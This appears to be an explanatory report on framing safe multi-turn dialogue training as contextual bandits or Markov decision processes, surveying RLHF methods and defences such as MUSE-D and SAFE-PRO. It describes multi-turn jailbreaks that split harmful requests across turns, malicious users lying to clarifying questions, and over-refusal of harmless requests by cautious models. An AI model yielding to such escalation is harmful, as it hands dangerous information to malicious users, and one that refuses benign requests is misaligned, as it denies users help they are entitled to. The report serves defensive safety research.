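# Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes in Training Language Models for Safe Multi-Turn Dialogue

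## What are the two ways to pose a conversation as a learning problem?

Contextual bandits and Markov decision processes (MDPs) are two mathematical descriptions of learning from reward. Developers who train language models to hold safe conversations have to pick one, often without saying so. The bandit description scores a reply without considering its effect on later messages. The MDP description includes how the reply changes what the user writes next, and gives the reply credit or blame for what follows. The choice matters for safety because harm can build up over several messages, as when a user escalates gradually or divides a request into parts that each look innocent.

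### Learning from scored replies

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. This comes late in a language model's training. The model first learns to predict text from the web, both good and bad. Developers can then pay people to write exemplary answers for it to copy, but Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to collect enough of them. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train the model.

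*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine candidate replies to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any prompt and reply a single score, $r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the score of $y_w$ rises above that of $y_l$. The language model then answered some 31,000 further prompts and was trained to produce replies that scored well. A penalty kept it close to its starting point so that it would not learn to exploit the reward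 model's errors.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward is an estimate of a noisy judgement. They had also put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A reward reflects the priorities of whoever gave the scores. In later systems a classifier or a prompted language model often does the scoring, and this report uses "judge" for any scorer, human or automated.

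### The terms, on one short dialogue

A parent asks a chat assistant for a cake recipe for a school party. The assistant might give a recipe for almond cake at once, or first ask whether any of the children has an allergy. The parent writes back, the assistant replies again, and the conversation ends.

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, so this conversation has two. The *history* is the transcript up to and including the latest user message. At the first turn, it contains only the parent's request; at the second, it also contains the assistant's first reply and the parent's answer. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the history. Suppose that here the model gives the recipe with probability 3/4 and asks the question with probability 1/4.

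Suppose a judge gives each reply a *per-turn reward* between 0 and 1. The recipe gets 0.7, and the allergy question gets 0.4 because it doesn't yet give the parent a recipe. After the recipe, half of the parents write back that a child is allergic to nuts and the cake is already in the oven. The model can say little to help by then, so its second reply scores 0. The other half ask a small follow-up question, and the second reply scores 0.6. After the allergy question, the parent supplies the facts and the model's second reply scores 1.

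The *return* is the total reward from a given turn to the end of the conversation. The *Q-value* of a reply is the expected return after giving it and then following the policy. The recipe's Q-value is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the question's is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. The *value* of the history is the expected return before the model has chosen a reply, which is 3/4 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 1.4 = 1.1. The *advantage* of a reply is its Q-value minus the value of the history, or how much better the reply is than the policy's average reply to the same history.

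| First reply | Reward now | Expected reward later | Q-value | Advantage | Advantage if only the reward now counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the recipe | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 | +0.075 |
| Asks about allergies | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.3 | −0.225 |

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The two formulations therefore train this model in opposite directions, even with the same judge and scores.

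The numbers are invented, but the case is standard. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. They write that a direct answer is usually right, but that asking a question may be better here, and a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds. Giving the judge better instructions is a real remedy, since it would then score the allergy question higher, but the instructions cover only what the person who wrote them foresaw.

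A judge may instead score only the finished conversation with a single *trajectory-level reward*. The training algorithm must then determine which replies caused the result, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

### The two objectives

Write $s$ for a history, $y$ for a reply, $r(s,y)$ for the reward and $\pi$ for the policy. The bandit objective is

$$J_{\text{bandit}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\, r(s,y) \,\big].$$

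One way is to pose the conversation as a contextual bandit problem, which means drawing a history from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (in practice, often a file of prompts or logged conversations), letting the policy reply, and averaging the scores. The name comes from a gambler trying to find which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, pays best. "Contextual" means that the learner sees some information before it chooses. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the web page is the context, the advertisement is the action and a click is the reward. The key condition in his definition is that the action does not influence which context comes next.

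A conversation breaks that condition. The MDP objective is

$$J_{\text{MDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\, \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, y_h) \,\Big], \qquad s_{h+1} = (s_h,\, y_h,\, x_{h+1}), \quad x_{h+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h).$$

Here $H$, the horizon, is the number of turns, and $P$ describes how the user answers. Only the first history comes from a fixed source. Each later history consists of the previous one, the model's reply and the user's answer. Changing the policy therefore changes both the replies given to each history and how often each history occurs. The bandit objective includes only the change in replies.

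A trajectory-level reward fits the same formula, with every reward set to zero except the last. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) poses multi-turn dialogue this way. Many formulations also multiply each later reward by another factor of $\gamma$, the discount, so that distant rewards count for less. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) sets $\gamma$ to 1 because dialogues end. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. In the cake example, the allergy question earns the higher total reward only when $\gamma$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, so a low enough $\gamma$ can favor the short-sighted answer even in a formal MDP.

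When $H = 1$, the sum has a single term, no second user message exists, and the only history comes from the fixed source, so the objective reduces to the bandit objective. Both Lang et al. and Gao et al. define ordinary single-turn RLHF as this special case. The bandit is an MDP that stops after one reply, which need not be the first in its conversation.

### What a bandit leaves out

A bandit-trained model can take earlier turns into account, though it is a common mistake to think otherwise. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) come close to this mistake in *Robust Critics* when they write that existing safety frameworks use a contextual bandit treatment and so ignore the trajectory of the conversation. They are right that this treatment ignores what comes after the reply, but their wording misleadingly suggests that it also ignores what came before.

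The usual conversion, which Gao and colleagues describe, treats the first $H-1$ exchanges and the last user message of a logged $H$-turn conversation as one long context and trains only the final reply. *COBALT* (2026) does something similar for programming. The context holds all previous attempts and test results, and training still optimises each new program greedily. A model can learn in the same way to decline a request at turn six when only the first five turns reveal its purpose, provided that the training data include such histories and the judge reads them.

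The bandit objective does not account for how the model's reply at turn three helped bring about turn six. That earlier reply may have been acceptable when scored alone. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports, from simulated conversations, that optimising only the per-turn reply can damage the conversation as a whole. Its remedy is another bandit, which works on a slower timescale and sets the relative weight that replies give to harmlessness and helpfulness.

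### Three choices that need separate names

Arguments about bandits and MDPs often run together three decisions that a developer can make independently.

The conversation histories can come from a fixed dataset, in which another model or an older version wrote the assistant's replies, or they can be *on-policy*, produced by the model being trained. With a fixed dataset, the model practises on conversations it did not help write, but after release it has to continue conversations that contain its own earlier replies, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this known weakness covariate shift. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides evaluations in the same way, into static tests, where the transcript is set in advance, and interactive tests, where the model's reply affects the next message. It places the MT-Bench family largely among the static tests.

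Another decision is whether to give the judge one reply or the whole transcript. The last is the horizon, meaning whether training credits a reply with its immediate reward or with the return.

Almost any combination of history source and horizon is possible. A developer can let the current model talk to a simulated user, pause after every reply, and credit that reply only with its own score, which gives on-policy histories with a one-turn horizon. Or the developer can start from a fixed logged history, have the model write two different replies, and play both conversations out to the end. Each such continuation is a *rollout*, and comparing the two rollouts lets the developer reward the replies for their returns even though the starting history was logged. This is easy with language models because, as Gao and colleagues remark, restoring an earlier state only requires feeding in the partial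 transcript again, whereas in robotics the ability to do so is a strong assumption. A judge that reads an entire transcript, including any escalation, may still be scoring only the latest reply.

When a new method outperforms an old one by combining on-policy histories, a transcript-level judge and a longer horizon, the result does not show which change caused the improvement.

### Tokens and turns

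The technical literature often describes ordinary RLHF as an MDP. This doesn't contradict the account above, because these descriptions count each token, typically a word or part of one, as an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes a *token-level MDP* in which the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. This transition is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The process ends with the reply.

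In the *turn-level MDP*, the action is a whole reply, and the next state depends on what a person writes back, which is random with probabilities the developer does not know. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO* that when actions are whole replies, a single-turn task is a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task is a standard MDP. *CPGD* (2025) omits the transition rule when it treats single-turn dialogue in whole replies, because nothing happens after the reply. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the bandit view is that a learner need not explore how the environment behaves when the environment only appends text.

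Classical RLHF rewards the whole reply as one bandit action but optimises the model token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call an interesting contradiction. This training looks ahead, but only to the end of the current reply.

A formulation is multi-turn if the process continues past the end of the reply and through the user's answer, whether each action is a token or a whole utterance. *ArCHer* (2024), for example, constructs a token-level MDP that spans several utterances and has the same values as the utterance-level one. To estimate a return in a multi-turn formulation, a developer must sample answers from real or simulated users.

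### The user's intent is hidden

An MDP assumes that the learner observes the full state of its world, but a chat model cannot observe what the user wants. The same question about a dangerous chemical can come from a worried parent or from someone who means harm. Belaire and colleagues treat the partner's intent as a hidden variable that the model must infer from the dialogue and revise as the conversation continues. Such a problem is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* defines the true state as the visible history together with the user's hidden goal. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also lets the intent change from turn to turn, as when the user revises a constraint or switches tasks.

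The transcript can stand in for the missing state. Let $b(g \mid s)$ be the probability of intent $g$ given history $s$. Averaging over intents gives

$$P(x \mid s, y) = \sum_g b(g \mid s)\, P(x \mid s, y, g),$$

a rule for the user's next message that mentions only the history and the reply. The same averaging works for the reward. The result is again an MDP, with transcripts as its states. Murphy explains that the probabilities $b$, the *belief state*, contain everything an optimal policy needs, and also that computing them exactly is hopeless in all but small problems. In practice the model reads the transcript, and whatever belief it forms remains implicit in its computation.

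Whether a model should refuse a request can depend on earlier turns. Belaire and colleagues suggest an illustrative reward of +1 for safely completing a task and −1 for complying with a harmful request. Suppose also that a refusal earns 0. If the chance of harmful intent is $p$, helping earns $1 - 2p$ on average, so the model should help when $p$ is 0.1 and decline when it is 0.6. The latest message may be worded identically in both cases, with $p$ differing only because of the earlier turns. A model that always assumes harmful intent will decline harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*.

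A bandit-trained model can also make this inference, since the conversation history is its context. But its objective never rewards it for choosing a reply in order to learn more. A clarifying question changes the model's later beliefs, and the benefit appears only in later rewards, which the bandit objective doesn't count.

The transcript is an imperfect substitute when part of it is missing. Models can read only so much text at once, and Li and colleagues note that long interactions may need to be truncated or summarized. If the lost part contained the first half of a request split across turns, neither formulation can recover it.

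### PPO, DPO and GRPO

The three training algorithms common in this literature can in principle work with either formulation, but developers normally apply them to the last turn of a dialogue.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples replies from the current policy, estimates their advantages using a *critic* (a learned model that predicts values or Q-values during training), and raises or lowers the probability of each token accordingly. It clips the update to limit how far each step can move the policy. When PPO is applied to the last turn of a dialogue, the history is the prompt, the model writes one reply, and the episode ends with a score at the reply's final token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* therefore calls this a "bandit environment". The critic predicts no further than the end of that reply.

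Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. It takes pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, measuring both against a frozen reference model. In dialogue, both replies answer the same last message, and the earlier turns stay fixed as context. According to Gao and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization* handles a set of multi-turn conversations collected by Anthropic this way.

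Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains without a critic. It samples a group of replies to one prompt, often about eight, and computes each reply's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage. When GRPO is applied to the last turn, the group consists of alternative answers to one user message, and the user's response to any of them does not affect the score.

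## When is a reward for each reply enough?

Scoring each reply on its own loses nothing when the best achievable reward from later turns is the same whichever reply the model gives now. Writing a program over several attempts comes close to meeting this condition. Conversations about risky subjects meet it only some of the time, and whether per-reply scoring is enough for them depends a good deal on whether the judge's scores already account for a reply's effect on later turns.

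### The condition

Let $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,y)$ be the value and the Q-value when the model gives the best possible reply at every later turn. The Q-value is the reward now plus the best expected return from the next history, $s'$:

$$Q^*(s,y) = r(s,y) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s, y\big].$$

Suppose the second term is the same number for every reply $y$. It then appears both in $Q^*(s,y)$ and in $V^*(s)$, which is the largest of the Q-values, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

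$$A^*(s,y) = Q^*(s,y) - V^*(s) = r(s,y) - \max_{y'} r(s,y').$$

If the model can do equally well later in the conversation whichever reply it gives now, the reply with the highest immediate reward also has the highest return. Greedy training, which uses only each reply's own score, then leads to the best policy for the whole conversation. This holds even if the choice of reply completely changes what the user writes next.

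### Recovering in one step

In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to programming. A model reads a problem, writes a program, sees test results and tries again. A bad first program doesn't rule out a correct one later, because the problem statement alone determines which programs are correct. They call such a task *one-step recoverable*, meaning that the model can reach a correct program in a single step from any intermediate state.

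They write $Q^* = r$, which leaves out the later attempts. The formula for $A^*$ above still holds exactly if every attempt earns a score and the number of attempts is fixed, because a perfect programmer then scores the same on the remaining attempts whatever came before. In their set-up, however, the episode stops at the first success, so a failed attempt followed by a correct one is worth $\gamma$, the discount, rather than zero. The correct program still ranks first for any $\gamma$ below 1, so the conclusion still holds.

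The formal definition of one-step recoverability is weaker than this argument. *COBALT* states it, for rewards between 0 and 1, as

$$-1 \le A^*(s,y) \le 0.$$

The upper limit holds in every MDP, since no reply is better than the best one. The lower limit means that a single bad reply lowers the return by at most one point, or one turn's worth of reward. Even within these limits, the reply with the highest immediate score may not be the best one. In the cake conversation, greedy training favors the recipe because it has the higher immediate score. If the second-turn scores there are the best available, the recipe's advantage is 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, so it satisfies the bound but is not the best reply.

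The bound controls how errors add up. Suppose a learner imitates an expert and goes wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $T$ turns. If each mistake loses at most one point, the total loss is about $\varepsilon T$. Without the bound, a mistake on the first turn can ruin every later turn, and the loss can grow as $\varepsilon T^2$. With ten turns and a 2% error rate, the loss is about 0.2 points with the bound and can reach about 2 out of a possible 10 without it. But the guarantee assumes the expert is worth imitating. In programming, the expert is whoever picks the program with the highest score. In the cake conversation, the top-scoring reply is a mistake, so a learner that imitates it makes the same mistake every time.

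Jain and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It takes the best program found for a problem in any conversation and trains the model to write that program after every stored history for the same problem. This makes sense only because the right answer doesn't depend on the history. The gains were modest. On a set of basic Python problems, with the best of five candidates chosen at each turn, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 50.7%, compared with 47.9% for a baseline fine-tuned on whole successful conversations. At eight billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same on that set (68.8% and 68.6%), and the baseline did slightly better on another.

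### COBALT: single-step training on stored histories

*COBALT* relies on the same premise. A reference model first attempts each problem in 16 conversations of up to three turns. The researchers keep conversations that contain at least one correct program, drop the problems that are too easy, and split the remaining conversations into partial histories. In training, the model receives one of these histories, writes 16 alternative next programs, and learns from their scores through GRPO.

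On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the share of problems solved rose from 22.7% to 31.7% for one eight-billion-parameter model (R1-Distill) and from 32.3% to 38.5% for another (Qwen3), gains of 9.0 and 6.2 points over the base models. Ordinary single-turn training had already brought the models to 27.7% and 34.7%, and adding the partial histories raised the scores by a further 3.5 and 3.2 points.

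The comparison with multi-turn reinforcement learning is less direct. After three revisions, the Qwen3 model trained on single steps scored 4.4 points higher than a published multi-turn GRPO result and 1.8 points higher than VeRPO, another multi-turn method. It scored lower than both on the first attempt, so its lead came from revising. *COBALT* does not treat this lead as a controlled estimate, because the systems had different training data and settings. The results still support the conclusion that greedy training can compete with training over a longer horizon on a task where the condition nearly holds. The task here was code generation, in which a test suite checks every attempt and incorrect programs do not harm anyone.

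*COBALT* also offers a theorem. Let $J$ be the average reward per turn on histories that the trained model produces itself, and $J_{\text{step}}$ the same average on the reference model's histories. Suppose the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the trained policy and the reference policy is at most $\eta$ at every history. Then the policy that is best for $J_{\text{step}}$ falls short of the best for $J$ by at most

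$$2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta} = O(T\sqrt{\eta}).$$

The proof starts from the reference policy, for which the two objectives are equal. A policy within $\eta$ of it can change the probabilities of replies only a little, so both objectives stay close to that shared value and therefore to each other. The proof uses only bounded rewards and the KL limit, not recoverability, so the theorem would also hold for a safety dialogue.

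This is weaker support for greedy training than it may seem. The bound is small because both policies must stay close to the reference model, and "best" means the best among such policies. If the reference model almost never asks a clarifying question, the comparison excludes a policy that usually asks one. The bound is also not especially tight. The KL loss stayed below 0.0005 during training, and for three turns the formula turns that value into a possible shortfall of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured KL loss is also a training average, whereas the theorem applies only if the limit holds at every history.

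The actual model may fail to recover from a state that a perfect model could recover from. Training raised the success rate only from 2.1% to 7.9% on problems where fewer than a quarter of the reference model's conversations contained a correct program. It raised the rate from 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where a quarter to a half of the conversations did.

The researchers also tested the effect of misleading histories. They swapped the expected outputs of some tests, so that a correct program appeared to fail, and counted how often a model rewrote its program to satisfy the false test. The count for Qwen3 rose from 229 in the base model to 855 after single-turn and *COBALT* training. The model had learned to rely on the feedback in its history, and did so even when the feedback was wrong. Adding stored histories with false test results to the training data, while keeping the training single-step,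 reduced the count to 85 but slightly worsened results on LiveCodeBench.

### Does a safety conversation meet the condition?

A reward for each reply is arguably enough when the next reply can still prevent the harm. A chat model can decline at any turn, whatever it has said before. Suppose a user divides a harmful request into six parts and needs all six. A model that supplies the first five, each harmless on its own, and declines the last has prevented the harm. Per-turn rewards can teach the model to decline at that point, provided that the judge reads the whole transcript.

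The analogy fails once the earlier replies are useful to the user by themselves, because a model can overwrite a bad program but can't take back information. If five parts are enough for someone who can find the sixth elsewhere, a refusal at turn six comes too late, and the best achievable future was already worse after turn five. A judge could restore the condition by counting the harm against each reply that discloses something dangerous, but it would then have to detect at turn three a danger that may not be apparent until turn six.

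The user's intent is a separate difficulty, because replies differ in how much they reveal about it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of requests that could serve good or bad ends, concluded that making answers more abstract is not a reliable way to stay safe. A general answer meant to help an honest user may still give a malicious one something to act on, so the model still has to choose between answering, refusing and asking for clarification.

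The condition also concerns $V^*$, the value under perfect later replies, and real models don't reply perfectly. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which a user with a harmless purpose follows up after an initial refusal. Thirteen of the models ended up giving more information when the user revealed the purpose over several turns than when the user stated it at the start. More openness towards a harmless user is welcome, but the models disclosed different amounts depending on how the same facts were revealed, and a malicious user can choose how to reveal them. Conversations that began with an outright refusal also ended up about as harmful as the rest, so whether a first refusal holds depends on the model's later replies.

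### Answer, refuse or ask

Suppose a user makes a request that is usually harmless, but 20% of the users who make it are malicious. The model has three options.

- It can answer, which earns +1 now. A malicious user then causes harm worth −20 with probability 0.5.
- It can refuse, which earns 0 and ends the conversation.
- It can ask what the information is for. This costs 0.2, because it delays the user. For the moment, suppose that everyone replies truthfully, so that the model then helps the benign users (+1) and refuses the malicious ones (0).

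Answering leads to an expected later harm of 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2. Asking leads to an expected later gain of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

| First reply | Reward now | Expected reward later | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the purpose | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The immediate rewards rank the replies answer, refuse, ask. The Q-values rank them in exactly the opposite order.

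A developer might respond by making the judge more cautious, so that it subtracts the expected harm from the score for answering. Suppose this lowers that score to −1, while refusing still gets 0 and asking still gets −0.2. The bandit-trained model now refuses everyone, including the 80% who meant no harm, because the scores include the expected harm of answering but leave out the benefit of asking a question. A model trained on such scores would look safe on a test of harmful requests but do badly on a test of over-refusal.

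The case for asking also depends on honest replies. If a malicious user lies with probability $l$ and the model believes the lie, that user gets the answer, which is worth 1 − 10 = −9 on average. Asking is then worth

$$-0.2 + 0.8 - 0.2 \times 9\,l = 0.6 - 1.8\,l,$$

and it beats refusing only while $l$ is below 1/3. If every malicious user lies, asking is worth −1.2, which is worse than answering at once, since the model has paid for a question and learned nothing.

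A more careful model would give less weight to what users tell it. Answering is worthwhile only when the chance of malice is below 10%, because the expected harm from a malicious user is ten times the reward for an answer. After a harmless-sounding reply, the chance of malice is $0.2l/(0.8 + 0.2l)$, which reaches 10% when $l$ is 4/9. When $l$ is higher, the model should refuse even users who give a good reason, so asking the question only lowers the reward by 0.2. This caution limits the loss from lying, but asking is still worthwhile only when $l$ is below 1/3.

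### Who supplies the foresight

Now suppose the judge gives each reply its Q-value as the per-turn reward: −1 for answering, 0 for refusing and 0.6 for asking. A contextual bandit trained on these scores chooses to ask, so it behaves as well as the MDP learner even though its horizon is only one turn.

This is a general fact about reinforcement learning. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that have a prior guess, $h(s)$, of how good each state is. They replace the reward with

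$$\tilde r(s,y) = r(s,y) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s') \mid s,y\big]$$

and lower the discount from $\gamma$ to $\lambda\gamma$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the original MDP, and the learner must discover the future from experience. At $\lambda = 0$ it is a contextual bandit, and all the foresight comes from the guess. If $h$ equals $V^*$, the new reward is $Q^*$ and acting short-sightedly is optimal. Values of $\lambda$ in between use some of each.

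The guess can be inaccurate in absolute terms as long as it ranks the states in roughly the right order. In one small example, Cheng and colleagues compared guesses based on a random policy and a short-sighted one. The random policy earned less reward from the starting point, but its values followed the same trend as the true ones, and the learner that used them found the optimal policy with at most half the original discount. With the short-sighted policy's values, the learner failed at the same setting. For a safety judge, this suggests that correctly ranking the situations that replies lead to matters more than forecasting the exact harm. A judge that takes its standard for a good conversation from short-sighted models could be worse than a crude one.

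Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, put a very similar idea into practice for factual questions. Like Lang and colleagues, they were concerned that raters cannot easily judge a clarifying question because they usually see only the conversation so far. They therefore had simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, answer it. The model then gave each user a final answer, and the label for the first reply depended on how many users got the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

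The model still learned from preferences between single replies, and only the labels took the next turn into account. Compared with standard labels, these labels improved the match between the system's answers and those the users wanted by 4–5% across three base models. A related version was 3% more accurate at deciding when a question was necessary. The simulated users had no reason to lie, so the experiment corresponds to $l = 0$.

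Foresight can also come from a learned model whose Q-values serve as rewards, or from an overseer who considers the likely consequences of a reply before approving it, as in the MONA proposal. To that extent, the dispute over bandits and MDPs is about which part of the training setup should predict the future. Someone who says that per-turn rewards are enough may be assuming that the judge already predicts well how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation.

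The prediction is still hard to make when it is part of the reward, because a Q-value belongs to a particular policy. Asking has a Q-value of 0.6 only if the model then acts on the user's response. If the current model asks the question and then answers everybody, including users who admit to a harmful purpose, asking has a Q-value of −0.2 − 1 = −1.2, and training on correct Q-values makes the model ask less often. A developer has to teach the second reply before training will favor asking, or teach both together and recompute the Q-values as the model changes. An MDP learner has the same problem. Even purely greedy training can teach the second reply when the histories already contain a question and the user's response.

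### MUSE-D: foresight in the choice of training data

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called MUSE-D that uses foresight to select its training data. In simulated conversations, an automated attacker tries to draw harmful content out of a model. A tree search explores many continuations of each conversation and records how often those passing through a given point end in harm. MUSE-D selects the replies that completed a harm, and replies from intermediate turns where the recorded failure rate was above a threshold. The model reflects on each of these replies and writes a safer one. DPO then trains the model on the pairs of original and safer replies, turn by turn.

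As in a bandit, the loss contains no future reward. But the search looks ahead to choose which histories to train on, so a reply that seems harmless by itself can enter the training data because of what tended to follow it. The search rates the user's move at that point, not the model's alternative replies. A high rating therefore marks a dangerous history, but the procedure does not continue from the safer reply to check whether the conversation ends better.

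The researchers compared MUSE-D with standard DPO under three kinds of multi-turn attack. On Llama-3-8B, the model used to generate the data, the two methods gave similar results. The strongest attack succeeded 36% of the time against the original model, 3.5% after standard DPO and 1.5% after MUSE-D. The largest difference was on Qwen2.5-7B, where one attack succeeded 38.5% of the time after standard DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D. But the strongest attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 47.5% of the time even after MUSE-D, compared with 54.5% after standard DPO and 78.5% with neither. This may be partly because Qwen2.5-7B trained on histories from a different model, but so did Llama-3-70B, and the strongest attack's success rate against it fell from 44.5% to 5.5%.

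So turn-level training on risky intermediate histories can improve on standard DPO without including a return in the objective. Its effect on honest users is less clear. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but a score for general conversation fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10 on Llama-3-8B. None of these tests measures whether the model declines harmless requests that resemble the early stages of an attack, which is the most likely side effect of training it to be cautious sooner.

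### SAFE-PRO: learning when to ask

In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to make the choice in the worked example. Their system, SAFE-PRO, handles images as well as text. In their main example, a user sends a photograph of two cleaning products that are dangerous when mixed and asks the model to follow the labels, without saying whether the products will be used together. The model would give hazardous instructions if it guessed wrong, but refusing would fail a user who only wants to clean a bathroom.

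SAFE-PRO asks the user a clarifying question when a score exceeds 0.65. Half of the score measures the model's uncertainty about its next reasoning step, and the other half is a learned estimate of whether that step leads towards an unsafe answer. The training data pair each question with a safe and an unsafe user response, so that the model learns to act differently on each. Asking a question is useless if the model ignores the response, and this supervised stage addresses that problem before reinforcement learning begins.

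In the reinforcement learning stage, the model talks to a simulated user and receives one reward for the whole dialogue. A safe final answer adds 1.0 and helpfulness adds up to 0.2, while refusing a harmless request subtracts 0.3. Each additional question subtracts 0.025. Because this penalty is so small relative to the reward for safety, the reward strongly favours asking whenever the user's reply is likely to be informative.

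The table compares SAFE-PRO with two other systems and with versions of itself that each lack one component. SRPO trains a model's reasoning within a single turn, and CollabLLM trains a model to collaborate over several turns. Attack success is the percentage of dialogues with an unsafe purpose that end in an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rates come from a separate benchmark of harmless requests.

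| System | Attack success (%) | Questions per resolved dialogue | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO | 41.20 | 0 | 38.4 |
| CollabLLM | 32.81 | 2.18 | 22.9 |
| SAFE-PRO without questions | 38.50 | 0 | 35.2 |
| SAFE-PRO asking on uncertainty alone | 30.82 | 2.05 | 31.9 |
| SAFE-PRO without the over-refusal penalty | 17.95 | 0.55 | 33.5 |
| SAFE-PRO | 15.83 | 0.62 | 19.7 |

Removing the questions undoes most of the improvement, as expected from the worked example. CollabLLM asks more than three times as many questions as SAFE-PRO but fails twice as often, so asking more often does not make up for asking at the wrong moment. The over-refusal penalty has little effect on attack success but greatly reduces refusals of harmless requests. With the penalty, SAFE-PRO refuses fewer of these requests than the untrained base model, which refuses 24.6%.

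But these numbers don't measure the value of a longer horizon. CollabLLM is also trained for the long-term result of a conversation, so the gap between it and SAFE-PRO must come from the reward, the trigger for questions or other differences in training. SRPO had no dialogue data. Cai and colleagues did not train a version on the same histories with a per-turn reward that credits good questions, and such a version might have done as well.

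The simulated users are also unusually cooperative. Those with an unsafe purpose confirm it when the model asks, so the reported attack success is for $l = 0$, the case in which asking is most valuable. The experiments never test a user who lies. A theoretical analysis by Cai and colleagues does cover lying, because its bound on the chance of an unsafe answer depends partly on $\delta$, the probability that a question fails to resolve the danger, and a convincing lie would count as such a failure. The same analysis describes a failure that can occur even with honest users. If the model is completely confident in an unsafe assumption, the uncertainty half of its score is zero, so the total cannot rise above 0.5 and the model never asks.

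## Which formulation does better when both are trained on the same task?

A fair test would keep the base model, the user, the judge and the optimiser fixed and change only how many future turns the reward covers. Few experiments do this. Gao and colleagues come closest, because they trained several intermediate versions alongside their multi-turn method, REFUEL (from "regressing the relative future"). The longer horizon did better in their experiments and most later ones, though usually by less than the headline figures suggest. All of these experiments measure helpfulness or success at a goal, such as a good lesson or a high sale price, rather than resistance to attack.

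### How REFUEL learns from whole conversations

REFUEL uses a trajectory-level reward but no critic. In each round $t$, it looks for a new policy that raises the expected Q-value of the replies without moving far from the current policy, $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,y\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

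A larger $\eta$ allows a larger move. The problem has an exact solution, in which the old probability of each reply is multiplied by an exponential of its Q-value:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)\big)}{Z(s)}.$$

The partition function $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the Q-value gives

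$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln Z(s) + \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}\Big].$$

$Z(s)$ depends on the history but not on the reply. Subtracting the same equation for a second reply, $y'$, therefore removes it:

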